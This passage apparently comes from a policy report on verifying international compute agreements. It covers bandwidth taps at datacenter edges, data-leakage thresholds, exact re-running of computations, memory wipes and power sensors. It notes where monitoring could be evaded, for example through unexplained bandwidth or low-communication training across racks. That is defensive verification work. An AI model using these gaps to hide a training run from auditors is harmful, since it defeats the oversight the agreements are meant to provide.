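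A pilot should first measure how much data could leak out at the edge. Cankaya calculates that exporting 0.01% of the output of a 100,000-GPU site takes 160 to 320 kilobits a second. If the pilot shows that data could escape faster than this, edge taps alone can't rule out such an export. Current methods of re-running exceed that limit, since they could leave about 10 megabits a second unexplained at such a site. Until exact re-running works in production, an auditor with a limit this strict also needs evidence from inside the site.

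A low leakage rate wouldn't be enough to judge training by, so the auditor should also watch research on low-communication training methods. If somebody trained a frontier model across hundreds of separate racks without losing quality, bandwidth caps would no longer be enough, and sampling between pods or regular memory wipes would become urgent. Bandwidth caps would also fall short, and these measures would be just as urgent, if the declared work explained only part of a site's chip-hours and power use.

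Copper taps become worthwhile when the work one rack could do between memory wipes comes close to the agreement's limit. This could happen if the limit falls, racks get faster or algorithms improve.

Other findings would make the move unnecessary or impractical. Exact re-running, combined with low limits on how much data each computation may receive and send, could rule out a frontier pretraining run without any record of the traffic between GPUs. Power sensors that withstand a serious attack might provide some of the same assurance at lower cost. If a pilot finds that splitters interrupt too many training jobs, the auditor should skip that level and spend the money on switches or sensors.

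Both sides should agree on these thresholds before the first tap is installed. Otherwise every request for finer monitoring will look like an accusation, and the operator will have a reason to dispute the measurements behind it. Fixed thresholds would also reward operators for making their work easier to check, since a site that can re-run its work exactly and has little unexplained capacity could avoid the more intrusive equipment.
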